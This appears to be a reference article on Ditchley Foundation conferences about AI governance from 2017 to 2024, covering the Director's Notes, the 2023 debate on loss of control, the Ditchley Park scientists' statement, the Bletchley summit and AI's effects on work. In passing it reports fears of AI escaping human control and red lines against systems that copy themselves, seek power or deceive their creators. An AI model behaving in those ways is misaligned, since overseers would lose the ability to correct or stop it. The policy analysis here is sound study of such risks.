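# Ditchley Foundation conferences on artificial intelligence governance and risk

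## What Ditchley is, and how it discussed AI before 2023

The Ditchley Foundation is a British charity that invites politicians, officials, company executives, academics and campaigners to a country house in Oxfordshire for two or three days of private discussion. Its subjects have ranged from nuclear power to policing. Artificial intelligence was at first one topic among many. It got its own conference in December 2017, and by December 2026 the foundation had published ten voluntary principles on AI, the Dumfries House Principles. Most of what outsiders know about these discussions comes from Ditchley's own summaries, so readers need some idea of how the foundation works and how reliable the summaries are.

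### The foundation

The philanthropist Sir David Wills set up the Ditchley Foundation in 1958 to support the alliance between the United States and Europe. The foundation's *Our History* traces his decision to his painful memories of the Second World War and to the dangers of the Cold War. According to Diplomat Magazine, Winston Churchill had spent many wartime weekends at the house, Ditchley Park, because it was safer than his official country residence when bright moonlight helped German bombers navigate. He also used it for early negotiations over Lend-Lease, the US scheme to supply Britain with war materials.

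Ditchley's trustees sit on a Council of Management, and a Director runs it from day to day. James Arroyo, a former Foreign Office official, has been Director since 2016. A Programme Committee of advisers meets three times a year to suggest subjects. The Wills family provided the original funding. Today, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Our Governance*, the programme depends on philanthropists, foundations and other organisations, while affiliates in the United States and Canada recruit participants from their own countries and sponsor their travel. A German board joined the affiliates in 2023.

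Ditchley has also sometimes held conferences in association with companies. *Ditchley in Context*, a review of the foundation's technology meetings from 1965 to 2020 written for its website by Evelina Griniute, an Oxford undergraduate, lists one in 2000 with Andersen Consulting and one in 2015 with Vodafone. Vodafone's association with a conference on the accountability of private companies looks awkward, but one of the ideas Griniute reported from it was that companies cannot police themselves and governments have to step in. One case doesn't settle whether sponsors shape the discussion, though it is some evidence against the suspicion that sponsored conferences simply favour their sponsors.

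### How a conference works, and what its summary is worth

In February 2022, two Ditchley staff members explained its method on a call with Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's minister responsible for digital policy, according to a rough transcript in a public archive (SayIt, 2022). They said that a typical conference has 30 to 40 people, and that the foundation had also begun to hold discussions for eight to ten people almost every day of the week. They put its wider community at about 10,000 people. They insisted that Ditchley is "not a think tank" and that it works through its guests, who sharpen their thinking in frank conversation and take the results back to their jobs. If that is right, much of Ditchley's activity leaves no public trace, and the published summaries cover only the more formal part.

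Attendance is by invitation. The chair is often a prominent outsider, such as the investor Peter Thiel, who chaired a conference on the future of the West in March 2017. Guests hear opening presentations together in plenary session and split into working groups for detailed discussion. In 2019 the groups met in the Tapestry Room, the Library and the West Wing Drawing Room, according to *2019 Ditchley Foundation Conference*, a planning page by Hackuarium, a Swiss community biology association that was on Ditchley's guest list.

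After a conference, Ditchley publishes a Director's Note, which its *Past Events* page describes as the Director's personal reflections. Each Note comes with a list of participants but, under what Ditchley calls the Ditchley Rule, never attributes a comment to an individual. The Notes of 2019 and 2020 end with the same disclaimer: "No participant is in any way committed to its content or expression." Their proposals appear under headings such as "Ideas, not consensus".

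A Note reliably shows who was on the guest list, what jobs they held, which subjects came up, and which proposals the Director thought worth writing down. Readers can't tell from it how many people liked a proposal, who objected, or what the Director left out. Notes occasionally report that "there was agreement" on a point, but that is still one person's impression of the discussion.

The 2019 conference covered machine learning and genetic engineering. Its discussion opened with an account of genomic prediction, the use of large genetic datasets to estimate a person's risk of disease. The participant list includes Stephen Hsu, a physicist who had founded a company called Genomic Prediction and had announced the trip beforehand in a blog post, *Ditchley Foundation Conference* (2019). Hsu probably gave the opening account, but this is an inference from his background and attendance. Attributing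 an argument about AI to a technology executive because they were present would also be a guess.

### AI at Ditchley from 2017 to 2019

Ditchley guests have complained that people in technology debates use words loosely and talk past each other. A few definitions help with what follows.

- *Machine learning* is a way of building software in which the computer works out its own rules from data.
- A *foundation model* is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks.
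- A *large language model* is a foundation model whose training data is mainly text, like those behind ChatGPT.
- *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.
- *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system do what the people responsible for it intend.
- *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary.
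- *Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

Ditchley says it has worked on AI for a decade. This is reasonably accurate, depending on what counts as work on AI. Griniute's list begins with two conferences on automation in 1965. In December 2016, a conference on manufacturing covered AI along with self-driving vehicles, advanced materials and blockchain. The first conference with AI in its title took place on 8–10 December 2017. The computer scientist Sir Nigel Shadbolt chaired the discussion, which was about how to make sure that machine learning "serves the open society".

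According to Griniute, the 2017 participants were radically uncertain about AI's effects but had little doubt that it was important. They worried mainly about states. AI might become a defining capability of national power, making population and territory count for less, and governments might respond with "AI nationalism", each hoarding its own data and talent. Sharing data openly across borders could prevent this and speed up development, but it would weaken privacy. Smaller countries, with smaller markets and less data, would struggle either way. Someone suggested a digital Geneva convention to limit the use of AI in war. The group expected AI's effect on jobs to bring short-term hardship but a good outcome in the end, though it would not rule out something more radical. Griniute's summary does not mention people losing control of AI systems, but it is a student's digest of a Director's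 impressions, so the omission is only weak evidence that nobody raised the subject.

Two events in 2018 show a cooler view of the technology. At a June conference on internet safety, the Ditchley Foundation recorded "cautious scepticism" about using AI for cyber defence, because such systems had proved brittle and prone to unexpected failures. In November the foundation held a panel in the Speaker's House in Parliament on what AI meant for Britain's relationship with the United States. Some there wanted Britain to build technology companies worth £100 billion and appoint a minister for technology. According to the foundation's *Cyber-romanticism or cyber-realism*, members of the audience objected, asking whether Britain wanted to copy America's concentration of economic power or would do better to support the next wave of smaller firms.

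Arroyo chaired the conference of 7–9 February 2019, the early one of most interest for the later history. Most of it concerned embryo selection, because clinics were already facing those choices. But the Ditchley Foundation's *The intersection of machine learning and genetic engineering* (2019) also has a paragraph on how machine learning works that goes beyond the usual complaint about opaque software. According to the paper, the computer sets its own rules for a task, and as it improves, its way of working moves away from human learning and becomes harder to follow, "even alien". It may then respond to signals that its designers neither noticed nor anticipated, and produce a result that is correct by its own learned logic but dramatically wrong in human terms. At that point the interests of people and computers could diverge. The paper calls this danger "the loss of human control".

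The phrase was in Ditchley's published record four years before the conference that made it a main theme, but with a narrower meaning. It referred to a single system, working on a task such as image recognition, whose errors nobody can predict. The Note contains no suggestion of a system that people would be unable to switch off. Its closing proposals deal with multilateral rules, data, security alerts and better "maps" of where the technology might go, and none of them is about keeping control of machine learning. Of the 45 listed participants, one, Pushmeet Kohli, came from DeepMind, the London AI laboratory.

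A two-hour side meeting on 8 February was about what some scientists were calling empirical computing, in which algorithms generate hypotheses and adjust them in response to feedback until they find something. More than a year later, the Ditchley Foundation (2020) published a report on the meeting, written by Kenneth Cukier of *The Economist*. The idea came up repeatedly at Ditchley, and was perhaps the closest its guests came in these years to forecasting that AI would do science.

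### February 2020: whose rules?

A year later, on 20–22 February 2020, Ditchley asked how countries could stay competitive and true to their values as technology accelerated. Julie Brill, a Microsoft vice president and former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, chaired the conference. The 35 listed participants, including Brill, came from organisations such as Google, Amazon, investment firms, drug discovery and vertical farming companies, the Canadian government, both Houses of Parliament, universities, the Trades Union Congress and the climate movement Extinction Rebellion. No one on the list represented OpenAI, DeepMind or a Chinese institution, although China came up often.

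The main argument was between national advantage and global rules. The Ditchley Foundation's *Technology, society and the state* (2020) sets out the case for national advantage. On this view, power now lay with a few companies, and four American ones were together worth $4 trillion. A country needed influence through major companies to have a say in the ethics of technology. Without them, it could only lobby other governments. Britain was third in the world in technology but had no companies on Silicon Valley's scale. It should therefore hold on to firms that grew out of its own research, protect them from early buyouts, and train many more computer scientists. One participant compared the country, "controversially", to an agrarian economy commenting on somebody else's industrial revolution.

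Others replied that if every country did this, little technology would pass between countries and everyone would be less prosperous. They also argued that competition was a poor way to deal with disease, inequality or climate change, and that AI's success should be judged by progress on those problems.

The disagreement is over whether a country gets its values into technology by owning the companies or by agreeing rules with other countries, and the Note does not resolve it. The practical problem with agreeing rules was that participants saw the multinational institutions as weak, and thought national governments were the most effective tier of action in most areas and often the only one. Owning the companies was a plan for Britain but offered little to smaller countries.

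Participants were closer together on regulation, or at least Ditchley recorded less dissent. They thought good rules speed up innovation because companies and consumers know where they stand, even if the rules are imperfect, and that other countries may also adopt them. As models, they cited Britain's regulators for financial services and fertility treatment, and the UN body that helps telecoms networks work together. Each of these deals with a fairly well-defined industry, and the Note gives no evidence that the lesson carries over to a general-purpose technology like AI. One obstacle it identifies is that officials often lacked the technical knowledge to get the rules right. The group agreed that governments could not keep pace with technology and should write flexible, general rules instead of trying to.

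The Note closes with nine ideas, including a sort of constitutional convention on how to govern technology, an agreed glossary, transatlantic work on deterring cyberattacks, a fresh look at the balance between identity and anonymity online, and national strategies for managing public data. The only idea that mentions AI by name is a national strategy for AI in education, which the Note calls "badly needed". The ninth is that climate change "is bigger than all of this". AI is also a small part of the rest of the Note, which lists machine learning alongside genetic engineering, quantum computing, robotics, self-driving vehicles and financial technology. The Note does include uncontrolled effects of AI among the "dystopian risks" that caused "genuine fear", along with surveillance and the manipulation of human DNA.

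### Early 2022: technology as the largest risk

Two years later, Ditchley had reversed that ranking. Its conference on "techno-democracy" was about how democracies could quickly adopt AI and other emerging technologies, for the sake of both competitiveness and core values. Ditchley dates the debrief, a follow-up session for its wider community, to 25 February 2022. The conference took place earlier, but the debrief does not give its date.

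The first theme in the Ditchley Foundation's *Techno-Democracy* (2022) was danger, although the title was about adoption: "The largest risk we face is from the technology we have created". The debrief argues that technology now changes exponentially while governments and industries expect steady change, so problems arrive before anyone knows that they are coming or what they are. It calls these problems "emergent properties", which is a loose use of the term, but the practical point is that institutions will respond too late if they wait for a problem to become visible.

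Participants also heard a warning that authoritarian states might cope better, on the grounds that free speech amplifies division and China can restrain both speech and capital. The counterargument was the risk of a state with power over every part of life. One suggestion was a digitally enforced "injunction", or pause, at times of crisis, possibly carried out across borders by large technology companies. It is unclear exactly what would be paused. The debrief's one concrete example of adopting AI is a pilot in the United States that used it to help citizens contribute to policy.

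The 2019 Note and the debrief both suggest that Ditchley's discussions did not simply turn from optimism to alarm when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The move from "climate change is bigger" in 2020 to "the largest risk" in 2022 is striking, but it is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind, since different people may have attended and neither document commits any of them to its views. The risk named in 2022 was technology in general, and people feared its speed and the slowness of governments. The debrief does not discuss alignment, or an AI system that its makers can't correct or stop. That more specific fear moved to the centre of Ditchley's discussions at its February 2023 conference.

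## 2023: large language models, loss of control and the Bletchley summit

On 23 and 24 February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, Ditchley held a conference on how large foundation models would affect society, the economy and government. The main subjects were information, work, and the relationship between governments and the companies building the technology. Loss of control was not among them, but *AI and creative destruction* (2023), the Ditchley Foundation's Director's Note on the conference, reports that participants came back "time and time again" to the disruption that rapid change would bring and to the possibility that the technology might "spin out of control". The worry seems to have come more from the guests than from the organisers.

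### "Grown rather than written"

The conference opened with a briefing on how large language models work, followed by demonstrations of a chat interface and Clova, a Korean telephone service. Clova calls elderly people to check on their welfare and keeps a record of earlier calls. Many listeners found one of its questions uncanny: "Are you still suffering with your stomach pain, Mrs Kwan?"

Someone described the code of these models as "grown rather than written". Programmers write the code that trains a model, but the "grown" part is a huge set of numerical settings, which the training process adjusts little by little until the model is good at predicting text. Nobody chooses those numbers one by one, and engineers can't tell just by reading them why the model gave a particular answer. In ordinary software, by contrast, an engineer can usually trace a fault to a line of code and change it.

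Participants thought alignment was "a deep and fundamental problem" with no easy solution. Developers can influence how a model behaves, but they can't inspect it to confirm that it will do what they intended. Models had already shown unplanned abilities that surprised their developers. They also made unexpected mistakes and generated very confident defences of them.

Auditors also can't scrutinise or debug a grown system as they would ordinary code, or know in advance what behaviour will emerge. Participants suggested adding guardrails step by step, and separately auditing the company that supplies a model, the model and each application. Testers can still check a model they can't read by trying it on dangerous tasks thousands of times, but this provides no assurance about situations they never thought of.

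### AGI in zero to three years

In 2019, "the loss of human control" at Ditchley had meant a single system making unpredictable errors. By 2023, some participants feared a larger risk and urged the others not to dismiss it: the accidental creation of AGI, or of a step towards it that might run out of control and, for example, do widespread damage to the internet. One question was which early-warning tests would show that people were losing control.

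The Note gives little detail on how this would happen. Models can write code, which would let them operate older software and, in time, robots. That explains how a faulty system could do damage on a large scale, but the Note gives no reason why people would be unable to stop it.

Some participants thought AGI might be as little as zero to three years away. Other scientists were more relaxed, and the two sides argued about it repeatedly. When the three years ended in February 2026, developers and forecasters mostly still saw AGI as yet to come, so the forecast looks too early, although there is no agreed test for AGI. But it was the early end of a range, not a best guess, and progress since 2023 has been fast enough that the relaxed view looks less plausible than it did then.

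The forecast about exams has proved more accurate. Participants thought that models then performing like average students would be outstanding "very shortly", and would soon surpass humans in some fields. Fattahi (2026) noted in a briefing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that by early 2026 AI had achieved gold-medal performance in mathematics and PhD-level results on science benchmarks. The briefing also records a warning that safeguards were not keeping pace, which fits the other half of the 2023 forecast, that more capable models would still occasionally behave erratically.

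### Adapt the law, slow down, or give everyone a model

Participants disagreed about whether existing regulation was adequate for large language models. Those who thought it was adequate wanted to regulate particular uses. If a model only aggregates existing material, copyright law applies to it. If its output counts as a new product, the company could be liable, for instance for spreading falsehoods. Others thought existing regulation "wholly inadequate", and some doubted whether even the draft EU AI Act suited such general systems. Participants also disagreed about whether to copy the US Food and Drug Administration's system of approving medicines.

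The main question is whether the danger lies in how a model is used or in the model itself. Officials can regulate uses with rules they already understand, but nobody can list all the uses of a system whose abilities surprise its makers. Regulating the model avoids that problem but requires defining a safe model.

Some participants went further and thought that slowing down development and release was "the only responsible step", because the institutions that might enforce safety rules were weak, blocked, uninformed or not yet invented. No one really expected a slowdown. Many of those present worked for the companies that would have had to slow down, or invested in AI companies, so this expectation was well informed and partly self-fulfilling.

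Participants were similarly split over who should have the technology. One group feared concentrated power and wanted personalised open-source AI agents, so that every country, company and individual would have some leverage. They thought the technology was already out and that spreading it was the only way to counter the dominance of a few companies. Open models might also help poorer countries to catch up. Others feared accidents and misuse, and thought that open source was itself dangerous and that fewer developers should have access. Both fears are reasonable, but only the decision to keep a model closed can be reversed later, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

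The conference's boldest proposal was for government-controlled laboratories to do the riskiest work. AI had no equivalent of the special laboratories that biologists have for dangerous organisms. According to the Note, private companies were driving 99% of the technology. A government laboratory would reduce the danger only if companies stopped doing the same work, and the Note doesn't explain how a government would make them stop.

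A legal duty to disclose safety information would be easier to introduce. It wouldn't make a model safer by itself, but officials would struggle to write stricter rules without knowing what developers have found. Participants also asked whether making developers liable when they deploy a model would encourage them to check it at each stage. Liability should work for harms that a court can trace and a company can afford to pay for, but it is weak protection against the runaway system some participants feared.

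The last of the larger proposals was about computing power. Training a leading model took tens of thousands of advanced chips, and participants asked whether governments should secure access to them and train "sovereign" language models that reflect national values. This revived the 2020 argument about owning technology companies, now applied to chips. But the Note is firmer this time about Britain, which "cannot realistically initiate a technological race for AI and expect to win". Britain might have more influence if it used its strengths as leverage in a multilateral effort.

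Ditchley acknowledged that security and geopolitics "were not discussed enough", including whether Western and Chinese models would diverge. Participants raised the energy use of AI but did not examine it. They also mentioned connecting language models to robots or drones without following it up, and left open what would happen if AI ran a company's communications or infiltrated its management. These last two gaps matter most for loss of control because they concern how a model would get the means to act.

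### The guests, and three government jobs

Of the 41 listed participants, 11 came from companies, 11 from universities and research institutes, seven from government and politics, and four from non-profit and international organisations. Five were investors, and three were journalists, authors or futurists. These figures count each person by main occupation, but several fit more than one group, so another count might differ slightly.

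Two people from Microsoft attended. The participant list also included Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind and Cristian Canton of Meta. Participants from the British government included its Chief Scientific Adviser, Dame Angela McLean, and officials from the Cabinet Office and the new technology department. The list has nobody from OpenAI, whose product had prompted much of the excitement, or from any Chinese institution.

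Within six months, three of the guests were working on AI safety for the British government:

- Ian Hogarth, an investor, became chair of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had an initial £100 million. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* announced this on 18 June 2023.
- Matt Clifford, who ran the investment firm Entrepreneur First, was the Prime Minister's representative to the AI Safety Summit from 1 August to 2 November, according to the UK government's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*. The next day he joined the advisory board of the new AI Safety Institute, and in January 2025 he became the Prime Minister's AI adviser.
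- Nitarshan Rajkumar paused a Cambridge PhD in April to join the technology department. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), a progress report, Hogarth recalled finding in June that Rajkumar was the department's only frontier AI researcher.

Ditchley invites people who are already prominent in a field, so a government looking for AI experts in 2023 would have found them without its help. The dates fit, and participants had said that the state needed to understand these models quickly, but neither fact shows that Ditchley supplied the government with its AI safety team.

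Rajkumar may even have been advising the government before the conference. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (August 2024) reported that he was leaving after two years with the technology department and its predecessor, which would put his start in 2022. Hogarth and Clifford clearly didn't need the conference to hear of each other. Clifford's February 2025 declaration includes a holding in Phasecraft, a quantum computing company that Hogarth chaired at the time of the conference, though it doesn't show when Clifford invested.

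Neither the announcement of Hogarth's appointment nor the Taskforce's progress report mentions Ditchley. The laboratories proposed at the conference would have taken over companies' riskiest research, whereas the Taskforce's job was to evaluate companies' models. Showing that the conference caused any of this would require evidence such as an official's testimony that a conversation there led to a decision.

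### October: scientists from China and the West

Chinese scientists did come to Ditchley Park that October, for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, convened it with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, organised and facilitated the event, according to its *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Ditchley Foundation were partners. It is unclear what Ditchley contributed apart from the venue. Only one of the 19 people who signed the resulting statement, the mathematician Yang-Hui He, had been on the February list.

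The statement, which appears in full in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), is much more specific than any Ditchley Note. The signatories recommended "mandatory registration" for creating, selling or using models above a certain capability threshold, including open-source copies. They said governments should monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require independent audits of frontier developers. Governments should also define red lines that "mandate immediate termination" of any AI system that crosses them, including all its copies. Developers of the most advanced models should demonstrate to regulators, during training and before deployment, that their systems will not cross those lines. The signatories also called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development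 budgets on safety.

The statement's weak point is that it doesn't specify the red lines. Its two language versions also differ slightly. In the English version, AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", but the Chinese verb is closer to "will".

### What governments signed at Bletchley

The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, just after the scientists' statement came out. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the summit's declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Both texts express concern about losing control of AI, but their proposals are very different.

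| Subject | Scientists' statement | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | "existential risk to humanity" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Control | Future systems may "escape human control altogether" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Oversight | Compulsory registration and independent audits | Developers' own testing and transparency; risk-based policies that may differ by country |
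| Dangerous systems | Red lines and immediate shutdown | No shutdown requirement |
| Safety research | At least a third of developers' AI research budgets | An international research network, with no spending target |

This is roughly what one would expect, since nineteen people speaking for themselves can agree to things that 28 governments can't. The scientists published their statement only a day or two before the summit, presumably too late to change much in the Declaration.

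According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants discussed some similar ideas, including presuming models dangerous until developers prove them safe and requiring an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure. They left these for later summits. The most practical result was a plan for governments to help test new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union as supporters of the plan, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China is not on that list, although it had agreed to the Declaration the day before.

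The summit also commissioned a scientific report on frontier AI from Bengio, one of the conveners at Ditchley Park. The report grew into a series, and Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and many colleagues published the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February 2026. Bengio was already on the Taskforce's advisory board by September 2023, so the commission is no better evidence of Ditchley's influence than the three government jobs.

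St George's House, which holds private consultations at Windsor Castle, convened one on AI on 19 and 20 October. The organisers "consciously omitted" existential risk and bias from the framework, according to the final report, *AI* (2023). The working groups dealt with misinformation, social disruption, dangerous activities and regulation. They argued that people who disagree about the level of risk can still agree that some of it is already here, and pointed to the coming British election.

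That is a good argument for acting on present harms, but it doesn't show that the distant ones are small. The report nevertheless ranks human misuse of AI as a greater existential risk than an out-of-control machine, although the subject had been left off the agenda. Some of its requests, such as one for an independent international body to receive reports of AI accidents, would have suited the scientists at Ditchley Park. The two sides may therefore have disagreed more about which danger to put first than about remedies.

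### What such dialogues can achieve

The day before the summit, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, published *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide to meetings of this kind. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) hoped that unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts would spread understanding of the risks and prepare the way for cooperation between governments. They had some stake in such meetings, since Fynn Heide had also signed the statement from Ditchley Park and was its press contact.

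Their best precedent is the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Historians credit Pugwash with contributing to the Limited Test Ban Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. At Asilomar in California in 1975, scientists drew up safety guidelines for recombinant DNA, and the US National Institutes of Health adopted their recommendations. But the Asilomar scientists were proposing rules for their own field's laboratories, whereas most of the signatories at Ditchley Park were academics asking companies to spend money and governments to pass laws. One exception was HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, which Guest and colleagues counted among the leading developers of frontier models.

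The guide also describes how a dialogue can do harm. Discussing how powerful AI may become can make participants keener to build it first. They may also reveal technical insights to rivals, or lose influence at home for dealing with an adversary. Guest and colleagues thought the risk of revealing technical insights was fairly small, because researchers who want to share them can already publish them.

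Ditchley Park only partly met the guide's recommendations for a venue. It is a comfortable house where people eat and talk together, as the guide recommended. But the guide also recommended neutral ground, and suggested Singapore or Switzerland. Ditchley is in a country allied to the United States, and belongs to a foundation set up to support the transatlantic alliance. The location did not stop four scientists from Chinese institutions from signing the statement.

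The series continued in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025, according to International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The Beijing meeting set the red lines that had been missing. They ruled out systems that can copy or improve themselves, seek power or deceive their creators, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to continue their own talks on AI safety. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Guest and colleagues had hoped for this kind of official cooperation, but both governments had strong reasons of their own to want it.

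## 2024 to mid-2026: democracy, work and education

After the Bletchley summit, Ditchley's guests spent less time on what AI models might do by themselves and more on what governments, employers and schools should do with them. Ditchley held two conferences on this within a month of each other in early 2024. Later meetings dealt with national security, economic growth and the news business, but for most of them only a short summary or an advance outline is public.

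### January 2024: AI will not "fix" democracy

The conference of 25–27 January 2024 was about how democratic states could best use AI. The one-paragraph public summary, the Ditchley Foundation's *Transforming democracy* (2024), does not name the guests, who came from business, government, technology and academia. They saw a tension between the need for regulation and the "frontier mindset" that innovation requires. In 2020, by contrast, Ditchley's guests had mostly thought that good rules speed up innovation.

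Participants debated how to limit disinformation while using AI to improve public services such as healthcare. They thought education and lifelong learning would be crucial to softening AI's effect on jobs. They concluded that AI can help improve and manage a democracy but will not "fix" it, because people still have to strengthen institutions and work together. This conclusion is hard to dispute, partly because the summary doesn't say which institutions need strengthening.

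The Ditchley Foundation's terms of reference, a background paper for guests, are more specific, though they contain questions rather than findings. America's allies already relied on the US government for nuclear deterrence, and were on course to rely on US companies for basic AI capabilities. The allies could accept this dependence, which was the fastest way to get the technology, or invest heavily in their own. But most of the data was on American platforms, advanced chips were scarce, and growth capital was hard to raise outside the United States. Open-source models might help the allies avoid these obstacles, but might also be less safe.

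Three working groups were to discuss, respectively, the state as protector, the economy and public services, and political life. The first group had the most dangerous topics, including military systems that make rapid decisions and are sometimes "confidently incorrect".

### February 2024: work and education

The Ditchley Foundation's *The impact of AI on work and education* (2024) is a full summary of the conference of 22–24 February. The guests came from Britain, the United States, Canada and Singapore, and included school and university teachers, education leaders, politicians, civil servants, journalists, social scientists, and analysts of technology and the labour market. Of the 33 people listed, four were from Britain's Department for Education, including the schools minister, Baroness Barran. Stephen Lecce, Ontario's education minister, also attended, as did Meta's education director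 and a co-founder of the Google DeepMind Institute.

They expected AI to change the economy profoundly but unevenly. A technology such as electricity can take 30 to 40 years to be fully adopted, but anyone with a browser can use a language model immediately.

The working group on jobs thought AI was already affecting finance, insurance, software engineering, law and medicine. It heard that some employers were considering "dramatic reductions" in graduate recruitment. An employer that hires fewer graduates saves money now, but may run short of experienced staff later. Each company can also hope to hire people its competitors have trained, so employers may not correct the problem themselves.

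Retraining was the group's other large worry. Ageing populations would make employers more dependent on older workers, yet there was little institutional support for retraining them. Participants recalled Britain's coal-mining communities, where unemployment had lasted for generations. They suggested lifelong learning accounts, a tax on data, and tax relief for training to match the relief for capital investment. The training relief might not change much, since British companies can already deduct the cost of ordinary staff training from their taxable profits.

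AI might also become a manager able to supervise any number of people, but it was unclear who would answer for its decisions. Participants mentioned Britain's sub-postmasters, many of whom the Post Office had prosecuted on evidence from faulty accounting software.

The main argument in the group on AI in education was about inequality. AI could save teachers time on planning and grading, and could raise attainment everywhere. But private schools could afford learning platforms that adapt to each pupil, while state schools would make do with general language models, whose accuracy and built-in world view would then matter a great deal. Participants also discussed how personalised teaching could let schools fix what a child must learn and vary the time allowed, instead of fixing the time for each subject and letting the amount learned vary.

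A third group discussed education for self-fulfilment, society and democracy. It wanted people to be able to challenge an AI system's output and "apply brakes". It also asked how universities might help to guard against existential risk. The group recognised that "self-fulfilment" may mean different things to educators in secure jobs and to students who can't expect to own a home.

British dependence on American companies, already a theme in 2020, came up again. Some participants argued that the seven major technology companies were American and that Britain, without a "billion-dollar tech company", had to accept decisions made elsewhere. "Billion" must be a slip, perhaps for "trillion", since Britain had many technology companies worth more than a billion dollars. Others replied that consumers get most of the benefits of new technology and that newcomers eventually challenge the big companies.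 The two positions are compatible, because British consumers could get cheap and useful tools while their government had little say in how the tools worked.

The summary sets out three practical steps:

- Gather evidence on how businesses, schools, universities, government bodies and armed forces are responding to AI.
- Give businesses incentives to share data on what AI and automation are doing to their work.
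- Raise public awareness of AI, including children's understanding of how it selects what they see on social media and how the companies make money from it.

Persuading companies to share data is probably the hardest. A company that publishes how many jobs it has automated may alarm its staff and help its competitors, and the summary doesn't say what incentive would be large enough. For education technology, there was a more definite idea of obtaining the data through public purchasing contracts.

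### Why the mood was better than in 2023

Overall, the summary records "more techno-optimism than techno-dystopianism". A year earlier, the discussion had kept returning to AI that might spin out of control. Only one person, Rajay Naik of Skilled Education, is on both guest lists, so the difference doesn't show that anyone had become more optimistic. The 2023 guests included many people who built AI models or invested in them, while most of the 2024 guests worked in education and training, regulated it or studied it.

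The subject probably also contributed to the optimism, because anyone asking how a school should use AI already assumes that the AI will do roughly what the school wants. Participants were optimistic mainly about the long run, when they hoped for new skilled jobs and a lasting demand for human teachers and carers. They expected a difficult few years first, though, and according to the summary the preference for human carers might fade "even, in fact, by next week".

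The guest list may explain the change. Guests with money in AI were enthusiastic, and the Ditchley Foundation's 2023 Note compares their excitement to the temptation to open the next door in Bluebeard's castle. But they also knew more about how the models behaved and were more worried, which is surprising given their financial interest. The calmer mood of 2024 is therefore little reassurance about loss of control, because most of the guests that year worked on other subjects.

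### The expectations about jobs and learning

The warning about graduate recruitment has held up fairly well. The conference also raised the possibility of layoffs large enough to be "national emergencies", but by late 2026 there was no sign of these in the United States, which has the best figures. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reported that the investment bank Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had blamed on AI since May 2023, compared with 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres. American employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month, so Goldman's layoff total is small. It is also uncertain, because companies choose which reason to give and Goldman has not shown how it counts, as Faisal (2026) pointed out in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff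 wave never arrived in 2026*, reported that Goldman expected the "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last another year.

Figures on young workers are better evidence of reduced hiring than layoff counts, which omit graduates who were never hired. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that unemployment among early-career technology workers had risen above the average for their industry. Faisal also cited an August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which put employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI about 19% below its expected level. AI may not be the whole cause. Wilkins noted that evidence of productivity gains was still scarce, and that one workplace analytics company had found AI users working 90 minutes longer a day.

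The concern about older workers looks justified too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reported that workers aged 35 and over were the worst affected and that their job searches were about five weeks longer. This is consistent with the figures for young people, who struggle to get a first job, while older people struggle to replace one they have lost.

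The conference's boldest claim about learning was that sustained use of language models could "already" deliver dramatic results and effective personalised teaching, but the Ditchley Foundation's summary cites no study to support it. The summary also acknowledges that education technology has a poor record, and that technology companies, educational institutions and government were not sharing the data they collected. Without that data it would be hard to tell whether pupils were learning more, so the conference's request for better evidence seems more justified than its claim.

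### National security and economic dependence

On 21–23 November 2024, Ditchley held the first full meeting of its Strategic Technologies Investor Council, with officials, venture capitalists and other investors from both sides of the Atlantic. The Annenberg Trust at Sunnylands, an American foundation, was a partner, and the organisers coordinated with the US National Security Council and Department of Defense. The Ditchley Foundation's *Strategic Technology Investors Council Meeting (STIC)* (2024), a short summary, is the only public account. The central idea was a "blue list" of companies with vetted investors, to keep untrustworthy investors out of sensitive technology. The council also proposed TRAIN, a transatlantic network that would give allies access to AI chips and data.

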